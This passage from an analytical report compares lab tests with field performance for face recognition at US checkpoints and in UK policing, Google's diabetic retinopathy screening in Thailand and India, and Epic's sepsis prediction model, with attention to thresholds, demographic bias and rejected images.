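The choice of camera does not always matter this much. In 2023, DHS had 1,633 volunteers take selfies with an iPhone 14, a Samsung Galaxy S22 and a Google Pixel 7, and ran the pictures through matching systems from 16 companies. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that the phone made very little difference to whether the software could process a selfie. Photographs on identity documents were much harder to process, and three of the 16 systems processed fewer than half of them.

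All three phones were recent models, and someone taking a selfie can hold the phone still and look at it. A checkpoint camera has to capture people of different heights as they walk past. The results would probably have varied more if the test had included old or cheap phones, which many people use.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* reports on 3,991 people who, between August 2023 and April 2024, used their own phones in their own surroundings to try five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity card. The products' false rejection rates ranged from 10.5 to 53.1 percent. In the DHS selfie test, the median system failed to match only about 0.2 percent of genuine pairs, but the rates are not directly comparable because the commercial products also checked whether the document was authentic and whether a live person was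 in front of the phone, and a rejection at any step counted as an error. The study was more realistic than the DHS test, but it did not test each algorithm with each phone, so we cannot tell from its rejection rates how much the phones contributed.

### What a mock checkpoint leaves out

Volunteers in a staged test are more cooperative than the public. In the 2025 kiosk study, the organisers asked the volunteers to follow every on-screen instruction. Tired travellers with children and luggage will do this less reliably.

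Lighting is a bigger problem for anyone using the results to choose a camera. Biometric Update quotes Vemury's view that capture problems have more to do with lighting than with image resolution. If so, the camera that did best in the facility's hall could do worse than other cameras beside a sunny window. A crossed test in one hall separates the camera's effect from the algorithm's, but the organisers would have to repeat it under several kinds of lighting to find out how much each camera's results depend on the hall.

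The rallies also provide little evidence about false matches of the kind that Rite Aid's customers experienced. They mainly count people whom the system should have recognised and didn't, an error that at a checkpoint usually leads an officer to look at the traveller's documents. The galleries are also small. The 2020 analysis of the first rally's pictures used 1,205 stored face images, whereas a search at a TSA checkpoint uses a gallery of around 100,000, according to a NIST presentation.

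The checkpoint results are also becoming dated, because the 2022 rally tested cameras that are now at least four years old and the facility's 2025 rally covered remote identity checks instead. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven products in the 2025 rally's document track met the security target.

Field data could show whether the figure of more than 99 percent for TSA's machines holds in airports, but the machines do not store data automatically and delete each photograph after a match. TSA and DHS officials told Nextgov in January 2024 that they do limited field testing, and that TSA can change the machines' settings to record data for it.

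## Police face searches in the United Kingdom

British police use face recognition in two main ways. In live recognition, street cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert nearby officers. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and software looks for similar faces among police photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested software for both. Its live tests use footage from real police deployments, so they resemble field use more closely than the staged checkpoints in Maryland do. Its test of the national database's software used better pictures than many that police submit, and took place after the software had been in use for years.

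### A live test in real crowds

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) tested NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC and then used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In July and August 2022, the laboratory sent 405 volunteers into the crowds at five police deployments, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most came from agencies that supply film extras, and some were police cadets under 18. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times in total and had a badge scanned after each walk, so the laboratory knew who had passed and when.

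The volunteers were not on the real watchlist. The laboratory saved the video and later replayed it against its own watchlists. To count misses, it used a list of the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 "filler" faces from police custody records. To count false alerts, it used the filler faces alone, so any match for a volunteer had to be wrong. The filler set had about 30,000 pictures for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black and White). The laboratory ignored matches for other passers-by because it could not check who they were.

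This design combines the known identities of a scenario evaluation with the crowding and lighting of an operational one. At a threshold of 0.60, the software recognised volunteers on 91 percent of walks at quieter times and on 85 percent when more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera. On the busiest day, it recognised 77 percent of volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91 percent of taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of the shorter ones.

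In Cardiff, the cameras failed unexpectedly in 33°C heat, and the replacement captured smaller faces at worse angles. Recognition dropped, then improved when the laboratory reran the video with looser face detection settings. The published results include that correction, so they are better than the software's default settings would have produced.

The test still lacked some field conditions. All five days were sunny, the volunteers' watchlist photographs were at most a day or two old, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

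### False alerts at different thresholds

The laboratory ran the video at five match thresholds. The last three columns of the table give the number of volunteers in each group who set off at least one false alert.

| Threshold | Walks with correct recognition | Walks with a false alert | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
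| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the volunteers with a false alert were Black, although Black volunteers made 29 percent of the walks, and the difference was statistically significant. At 0.60, the software's default, the difference was not significant, and Mansfield judged the system "equitable" at that threshold and above. The laboratory defines a system as equitable if the groups' results don't differ, if the difference is not statistically significant, or if it has no practical consequence.

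There were no false alerts at 0.64 and too few at 0.60 for a reliable comparison. With looser face detection settings, seven volunteers had false alerts at 0.60. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were White. White volunteers made 45 percent of the walks, so if seven people were picked in proportion to walks, the chance that none would be White is about 1.5 percent. This calculation is rough and was made after seeing the result, but it suggests that the disparity persisted at 0.60. The better argument for a high threshold is that it reduces false alerts for everyone, so any remaining disparity affects fewer people.

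### How crowd and watchlist size affect false alerts

The software compares each passer-by with every picture on the watchlist, so the false positive identification rate grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, as long as false alerts are rare. With the looser settings and a threshold of 0.60, the rate was 0.30 percent for a list of 178,000 pictures. At that threshold and those settings, a list of 10,000, close to the size the Metropolitan Police had been using, would give a rate of about 0.017 percent, or 1 in 6,000 passers-by. A list of 1,000, more typical of South Wales, would give about 1 in 60,000.

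The error rate per comparison is the same in all three cases, at about 1 in 59 million. Multiplying it by the size of the list and the size of the crowd gives the expected number of false alerts in a day. The table shows this calculation for the smallest and largest crowds in the 2022 test.

| Pictures on watchlist | Cardiff, 7,000 people | Oxford Street, 38,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
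| 10,000 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 178,000 | 21 | 114 |

A force using a short list in Cardiff would get one false alert every eight or nine such days, while a force using the full test list on Oxford Street would get one about every four minutes. Both figures depend on the real watchlist pictures being as good as the test's. Mansfield notes that poor watchlist pictures had increased false alerts in earlier deployments, which supports the FTC's explanation of what went wrong at Rite Aid.

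### Results from London deployments

Earlier versions of NeoFace had a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 with lists of 2,000 to 4,000 pictures, and recognised about 72 percent of the people they should have. But Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's trials in 2019, could confirm only 8 of 42 matches as correct. Some of the other 34 were never checked, because officers did not stop everyone the system flagged.

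These figures are compatible because wanted people are rare. If ten of 24,000 passers-by were wanted, the older software would produce about 24 false alerts and seven correct ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alerts would be right. The laboratory's test can't predict that share, because the share depends on how many wanted people walk past.

False alerts have been much rarer in recent deployments. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police recorded ten among more than three million faces, or about 1 in 300,000. The laboratory's estimate for a threshold of 0.60 and a list of 10,000 would have implied about 500. A higher threshold could explain much of the difference, because the 2022 test produced no false alerts at 0.64. The laboratory concluded from this only that the rate for a list of 10,000 would be below 0.004 percent, or up to about 120 false alerts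 in three million faces, well above the ten recorded. The test correctly indicated that false alerts would be rare at a high threshold, but its 4,000 walks were too few to measure the rate.

The deployment figures don't include the number of wanted people the cameras missed. False alerts can also do harm even when they are rare. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the cameras wrongly identified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

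### New software on the old footage

The National Physical Laboratory has since used the 2022 footage to test other software. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives results for a competing product, whose scores are on a different scale. At a threshold of 55, which some deployments have used, the software recognised volunteers on 89 percent of walks and produced seven false alerts against about 180,000 filler faces. At 50, it produced 21 false alerts, and the difference between ethnic groups became statistically significant.

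The laboratory then took watchlist size into account. Police guidance suggests a false positive rate below 1 in 1,000 in most deployments. At a threshold of 50, the rate for Black women was 2.67 percent with the full watchlist. Scaled down to a list of 18,000 pictures, the rate is about 2.7 in 1,000, and the laboratory judged the system not equitable. With 1,800 pictures, the rate is about 0.27 in 1,000, and the same software passed at the same threshold. The 2.67 percent estimate is uncertain because only 60 Black women took part, and its standard error was 1.73 percentage points.

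*Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, a summary on the police science website Science & Technology in Policing, mentions that the laboratory considered thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. It reports that group differences were not significant at 55 and 63 but leaves out the result at 50. A force that read only the summary would not know how little the threshold could drop below 55 before group differences became significant.

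Every new product is tested on the same footage, so its results reflect the cameras and summer weather of 2022, and forces still have to check their own installations. Essex Police paused live deployments after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

### The Police National Database

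Police forces across the UK can search about 19 million custody pictures in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), face search was introduced there in 2013 and last upgraded in 2021, and forces now run around 25,000 searches a month. Cognitec supplies the software. The government commissioned the laboratory's test in winter 2023, about ten years after the first searches.

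Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already shown more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, although the system made seven times as many correct matches as before the upgrade. Police forces made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the version the laboratory tested was old by the time the results came out, and Cognitec's newer algorithms make fewer errors.

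The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, which reused photographs of 401 volunteers from 2022, including custody-style portraits, phone pictures and selfies. The laboratory searched for the volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures, 3,513 times with the person's own picture in the gallery and 3,914 times without it. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results with a threshold, and its last four columns give the false positive identification rate.

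| Threshold | Right person returned | All | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At 0.80, the error rate was 9.9 percent for Black women, 0.4 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for White women. Such an error usually puts someone whose custody picture is in the database at risk, because the software may present that person to investigators as a possible suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the submitted picture.

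*Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), a summary of the 2023 test by the police body Science & Technology in Policing, reported "no demographic performance variation" in retrospective searches with NeoFace. This was true of correct matches, since NeoFace ranked the right person first every time. But the laboratory applied no threshold to those searches, so it did not calculate their false positive rate. The scores showed the same imbalance as in the live test. Of the 17 volunteers whose pictures scored at least 0.56 against a stranger's, 11 were Black.

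### Which threshold the police used

The published false positive rates of 0.04, 4.0 and 5.5 percent were all measured at a threshold of 0.80. The laboratory chose that threshold for comparing groups because the differences were visible there. It does not identify the threshold police used. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using.

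According to the Home Office's summary, the software returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches "at the operational setting used by police" when that person was in the gallery. If this figure comes from the laboratory's table, the threshold can't have been 0.85 or 0.90. It was probably 0.80 or lower, and if it was below 0.80, the false positive rates were higher than the published ones. The summary gives no false positive rate for the operational setting. It says only that the software is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

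A threshold that produces almost no false matches among the test gallery's 180,000 faces could produce many among the 19 million in the real database, which is about 105 times as large. By the proportional rule, the test's rate of 0.2 percent at a threshold of 0.85 would become roughly 20 percent. This estimate is rough, partly because the test gallery held equal numbers from each group and the real one does not. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that police forces had also searched the passport database, which has pictures of over 45 million people.

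### Raising and restoring the threshold

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the laboratory's findings became public. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the chiefs' council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads and that "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit". The council reversed the decision the following month.

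Police argue that a potential match is only a lead. The Home Office says that a trained operator and an investigating officer must each examine it, and that they need other evidence before acting. On this view, including a wrong face on the list takes up some staff time, while omitting the right one may leave a serious crime unsolved. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches. This is weak evidence that the searches are safe, because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match.

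Critics objected to both the decision and the secrecy. Fussey told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and that wrong matches also waste police resources. Liberty (2025), a civil rights organisation, called it deeply troubling that police had continued to roll out a system they knew was biased. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said the technology had gone into operational use without adequate safeguards. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025 and said it was disappointed in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

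The fall from 56 to 14 percent is much larger than the laboratory's results for correct matches would suggest, though it does not show how many useful leads the higher threshold removed. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the share of correct matches returned from 99.0 to 91.9 percent. If every potential match in the field had been correct and the system had performed the same on police pictures as on test pictures, the change would have reduced the 56 percent to about 52.

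Assuming the new threshold was no higher than 0.90, there are two likely explanations for the lost matches. Many may have been wrong, in which case the forces lost less than they thought. Or many may have been right but scored low because the pictures were poor, in which case the figure of over 99 percent does not apply to real searches. Both probably contributed, since Bhatta and Pangelinan's team found that blurring a picture lowers the scores of true matches. Police could have checked by tracing a sample of the lost matches to see which had identified the right person.

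### What inspectors found in 2026

At the Home Office's request, the police inspectorate examined how forces use retrospective searches, and it published its findings in November 2026. It counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, according to *Facial recognition technology: 291,341 UK police searches* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. About 74 percent returned at least one possible match. Lowering the threshold also produces more matches, so this figure does not mean that accuracy had improved.

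The inspectors found that the human checks did not always work as the Home Office had described. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. The laboratory had explicitly excluded human review from its test, so its results were not evidence for or against the claim that review would correct the software's bias.

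Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The Home Office had said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement with settings at which results did not differ significantly between groups, and that operational testing would begin in early 2026.

Some users had submitted pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. In the 2022 photo sessions, the photographers had generally retaken blurred pictures, and the laboratory had cropped the images to a single face. In 2023, Mansfield warned that accuracy might be lower with worse images and suggested testing them, for example by degrading the existing photographs in a controlled way. The laboratory's 2025 test of the national database's software reused the good-quality photographs from 2022.

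## Eye-disease screening in Thai clinics

Researchers also tested Google's eye-screening software on good pictures before Thai clinics used it, but in this case they published how many bad pictures they had left out. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if not caught early. Screening staff photograph the retina, and a grader rates the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, meaning abnormal new vessels have grown. Moderate or worse retinopathy is "referable", meaning the patient should see an ophthalmologist. "Vision-threatening" disease is severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina.

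Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of them in Bangkok. Its national screening programme began in 2013 and aimed to reach 60 percent of diabetic patients, but it reached fewer than half in its first years, partly because it lacked trained graders.

### The test on stored photographs

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the software on archived photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions, taken with the cameras the programme used. In each region, an ophthalmologist, nurse or technician who normally graded for the programme judged the same photographs, so the study compared the software with the people it might replace.

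For referable retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 97 percent and the human graders' was 74 percent. Specificity was 96 percent for the software and 98 percent for the graders. The software would have failed to refer 18 of the 398 photographs showing proliferative disease, and the graders 56.

These figures depend on how the team decided which grade was right. A panel of retina specialists judged mainly the photographs on which the software and the human grader disagreed. Where the two agreed, the team generally accepted their grade, although both could have been wrong. To estimate the effect of such errors, the panel also checked 5 percent of the agreed cases. Extrapolating from that sample lowered the software's sensitivity by about 11 percentage points, to 86 percent, and the graders' sensitivity to 61 percent.

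The team also set aside 4,595 of its 29,943 photographs, or 15 percent, because the software, the regional grader or both considered them too poor to judge. It excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases as well. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may have inflated the software's performance.

The team had expected to lose about 20 percent of the photographs and allowed for this in its sample size. That makes sense in a study of grading accuracy, but in a clinic, a patient whose photograph is unusable still needs a result.

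Such exclusions are common. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) reports that a test at a Spanish hospital excluded 259 of 7,454 photographs as ungradable, although the paper's full title refers to "real clinical settings".

### What happens to patients with unusable photographs

The effect of rejected photographs depends on what the clinic does next. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have referable disease, and the software has the same 97 percent sensitivity and 96 percent specificity as in the Thai test. The table compares three versions of this programme. In one, the software rejects no photographs. In the other two, it rejects the photographs of 20 percent of patients, at the same rate for those with and without referable disease.

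| Rejected patients | People with disease whom a specialist sees | People without disease whom a specialist sees | Total appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | 360 | 1,330 |
| 20%, and all attend a specialist | 976 | 2,088 | 3,064 |
| 20%, and none attend a specialist | 776 | 288 | 1,064 |

The software is equally accurate in all three programmes on the photographs it accepts. But specialists see more than twice as many people in the second programme as in the first, and nearly a quarter of the people with disease in the third go undiagnosed. A real programme would probably fall between the second and third, because only some patients can travel to another appointment.

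The example assumes that disease is as common among rejected patients as among the rest, which may be optimistic. In *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022), Srinivasan, Surya and colleagues reanalysed part of the Thai collection and found that patients with ungradable photographs were on average eight years older than the others and had worse eyesight. If they also have more disease, losing them does more harm than the table shows.

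The camera may matter too. Going by Srinivasan and colleagues' figures for each model, the ungradable share ranged from about 6 percent with a 12-megapixel camera to 43 percent with a 2-megapixel one. An 18-megapixel camera had 22 percent, so higher resolution did not reliably help. Each camera was used on different patients, so some of the variation may be due to age or to the staff and lighting at each site.

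### Observation in eleven clinics

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a study of how nurses used the software. Over eight months, Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, where they watched eye screenings and interviewed the nurses.

Before the software arrived, nurses typically emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. The results took another week or two. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message and usually had an answer within days. The software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

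In practice, the software rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had designed it to reject any below a certain quality, to avoid unreliable results. But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected pictures.

The clinics told patients with rejected photographs to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. This was a burden for anyone who had no car or could not easily take time off work. These referrals particularly frustrated nurses who had looked at the photograph themselves and seen no sign of disease.

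The nurses may have been wrong about those photographs. In the 2019 test, specialists reviewed a sample of pictures whose gradability was in dispute and agreed with the software 71 percent of the time. But a patient whose photograph is too poor to grade confidently does not always need a referral. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that Google changed the study's protocol during the research so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable photographs alongside the patient's medical records before a referral decision. This reduced unnecessary travel without changing the software, but it used some of the specialist time that the software was meant to save.

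Slow internet connections caused further delays that a test on archived photographs could not have revealed. The software ran on remote servers, so the clinics had to upload every photograph. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

Some nurses hoped to learn from the software's grades, and several wanted to cite them when doctors dismissed the nurses' own readings. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

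Better photography can also reduce the number of patients whose pictures are unusable. In an experiment with DeepDR, a different system, staff photographed 1,294 people over 65 and received immediate feedback on picture quality. *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum* reports that 28.7 percent of the first pictures were inadequate. Staff retook each of these once, and 71.6 percent of the new pictures were good enough, which left about 8 percent of the total unusable. The Thai clinics might not have done as well, since some nurses there were already retaking pictures and the lighting stayed the same.

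### Accuracy in working clinics

Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) measured whether the software's grades were right, which the field study had not established. Their study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, was prospective, meaning that they enrolled patients first and then recorded what happened. Between December 2018 and March 2020, nine primary care sites in the national programme used the software on patients who were due for screening. In real time, it graded the photographs and recommended whether to refer each patient. The analysis covered 7,651 people.

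As a safeguard, a retina specialist from the region also read every photograph. The team compared the software and these specialists with a reference grade from a separate panel of retina specialists. The table gives the results for vision-threatening disease.

| | Software | Regional retina specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
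| Share of positive results that were right | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy and specificity were not. The software was therefore at least as good as specialists at this task, and specialists are a higher standard than the programme's usual graders.

The 97 percent sensitivity from 2019 was for referable disease, a broader category, so it is not comparable with the 91.4 percent from the clinics. For severe or proliferative retinopathy or macular oedema, the 2019 test found a sensitivity of 93.6 percent and a specificity of 98.2 percent. The difference in sensitivity between that test and the clinics is within the margin of error. Specificity fell by more than the margin of error, as the share of people without vision-threatening disease whom the software wrongly flagged rose from 1.8 percent in the 2019 test to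 4.6 percent in the clinics.

Part of that rise may come from differences between the studies. The 2019 team counted results per photograph, while the later team counted them per patient. The 2019 team also accepted most grades on which the software and human agreed. The later study excluded people with a previous diagnosis of vision-threatening disease or earlier laser treatment, some of whom were in the archive. Overall, the test on stored photographs predicted the software's grading accuracy in the clinics fairly well.

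It was much less informative about how many patients the clinics would refer to a specialist. In the prospective study, they referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5 percent, for retinopathy, macular oedema, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. At that rate, screening 60 percent of Thailand's diabetic patients each year would produce about 850,000 referrals, or about 570 per ophthalmologist. The total does not show how many referrals were due to ungradable photographs alone. A 2026 review, Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, puts the share of images rejected in this study at 8 to 39 percent. If the range reflects differences between clinics, some had a rejection rate about five times as high as others.

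Yuan and Lee, ophthalmologists at the University of Washington, argued in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (2022) that the study left the main benefits "implied but unproven". Faster results might make patients more likely to attend their referral, and the software might free graders for other work, but the study did not quantify either effect. It also paired the software with retina specialists, whom the national programme does not normally use as graders. Even perfect screening helps only patients who can then get treatment.

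### Larger deployments and comparisons

Aravind Eye Hospitals has used Google's software on a much larger scale in India, screening more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites. Several members of the research team work for Google.

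Among gradable photographs, the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy was 97.0 percent and its specificity was 96.4 percent. It graded four of these cases as only moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so it missed none of them. With 146 such cases in the sample, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2 percent. When the team included macular oedema, 3.7 percent of patients with sight-threatening disease would have gone without a referral. The sample also left out photographs on which the three human graders could not agree, so it again lacked some of the hardest cases.

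The software still rejected a high share of the photographs as ungradable for retinopathy, 20.9 percent compared with 13.1 percent for the human graders. The graders could therefore judge at least 37 percent of the photographs it rejected. It rejected about a third of the photographs of people over 60. It rejected more photographs (947) than it graded as showing moderate or worse retinopathy (674).

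Brant and colleagues explain that Google had set the quality threshold to favour accurate grading. A stricter threshold tends to improve the software's accuracy by removing the pictures it is most likely to get wrong, but it leaves more patients without a result. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the rejection rate. The Indian sites took up to three photographs per eye and dilated the patient's pupils if all were ungradable. If the sample included first attempts, the share of patients who left without a result was lower than the 20.9 percent reported for photographs. However, one ungradable eye was enough for a referral, so the share of patients affected could also have been higher than that figure.

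Accuracy does not always carry over to harder conditions as well as it did for Google. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a Zeiss product whose developers had used photographs of dilated pupils. Field workers in India went from house to house with handheld cameras, taking photographs without dilating pupils, and the product identified only 62.7 percent of referable cases.

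Two products with similar sensitivity can also differ greatly in how much work they save. Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in north-east London. All eight detected at least 95.8 percent of proliferative cases, but they flagged between 4.3 and 61.4 percent of people without visible retinopathy, depending on the system. In England's programme, where human graders would check every flagged case, the best system would remove 77 percent of visits from the graders' queue and the worst would remove 26 percent.

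There is also some direct evidence that immediate screening improves the service. In a randomised trial of young people with diabetes, also described in Retinal Physician, everyone offered AI screening at their appointment completed an eye examination, compared with only 22 percent of those given an ordinary referral to an eye-care provider. This supports the hope that Yuan and Lee called unproven, although the young people in the trial were probably easier to photograph than the older patients whose images Google's software most often rejects.

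## A sepsis warning model across hospitals

It is harder to establish afterwards who had sepsis and when it began than to grade a retinal photograph, which specialists can look at again and agree on. Sepsis is a severe inflammatory reaction to an infection, and it stops organs from working properly. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it.

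More than half of US hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that predicts sepsis from those records. Epic built the first version on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a new score between 0 and 100 about every 15 minutes, and each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert.

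### The Michigan results

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They examined its scores for 27,697 patients across 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7 percent. The area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Epic's documentation and the results it had presented with other health systems gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

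Michigan's alert threshold was a score of 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. At that threshold, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67 percent). It caught the other 843, so staff would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case.

Suppose a ward with the same rates admits 1,000 patients a year, about 66 of whom develop sepsis. The model flags 181 patients, of whom 22 have sepsis during their stay, and misses the other 44 cases. About one in eight flagged patients has sepsis, compared with one in 15 patients overall, so an alert not quite doubles a patient's estimated risk. The lack of an alert provides little reassurance, because about one in 18 unflagged patients also develops sepsis.

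The figure of eight applies only if staff assess each patient once, at the first alert. If they reassessed a patient every time the score exceeded 6, they would need 109 assessments to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Even a correct alert may give staff no new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics before onset or within three hours of it. The other 183 did not, which is one for every 38 patients the model flagged, with or without sepsis. About 40 percent of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, or roughly 680, also went without timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients who could have benefited most from an earlier warning.

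### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said ward doctors and nurses would need a higher threshold, and that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

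Michigan's hospital operations committee had chosen this threshold for real alerts. Raising it would have reduced false alerts, but the model would then have missed more than the 67 percent of cases it already missed. Changing the threshold would not have affected the area under the curve, which covers all thresholds.

Epic had been fairly open about false alerts. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* (2019) cites an Epic report in which 16 percent of alerts were right at a low threshold. At Michigan, 12 percent were right. A hospital that had read the report would have expected many false alerts, but also that the model would rank patients much better than it did.

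Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong. He explained in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the university's health policy institute, that Epic and the Michigan researchers had defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss some cases. The Michigan researchers used public health and Medicare criteria, which rely largely on clinical signs such as organ dysfunction.

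Epic's test and Michigan's therefore differed in their patients, in what counted as a case, and in which scores could count as early warnings. Later studies have examined these differences more or less separately.

### Scores from after treatment had begun

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, kept the model, the hospital and the definition of sepsis the same and changed only which scores they counted. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The last row of the table counts only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that they already suspected sepsis.

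| Scores counted | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model looks very good in the first row and useless in the last. In about 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. Antibiotics were also one of the model's inputs, so a score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them.

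When scores from the whole stay were counted, the model did better at Michigan than in Epic's own results, so unusual patients alone are unlikely to explain the 0.63.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is not entirely due to the model's use of clinicians' orders, since there is also less information about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no orders, only data such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so more than half of the original model's drop might have occurred even without the orders.

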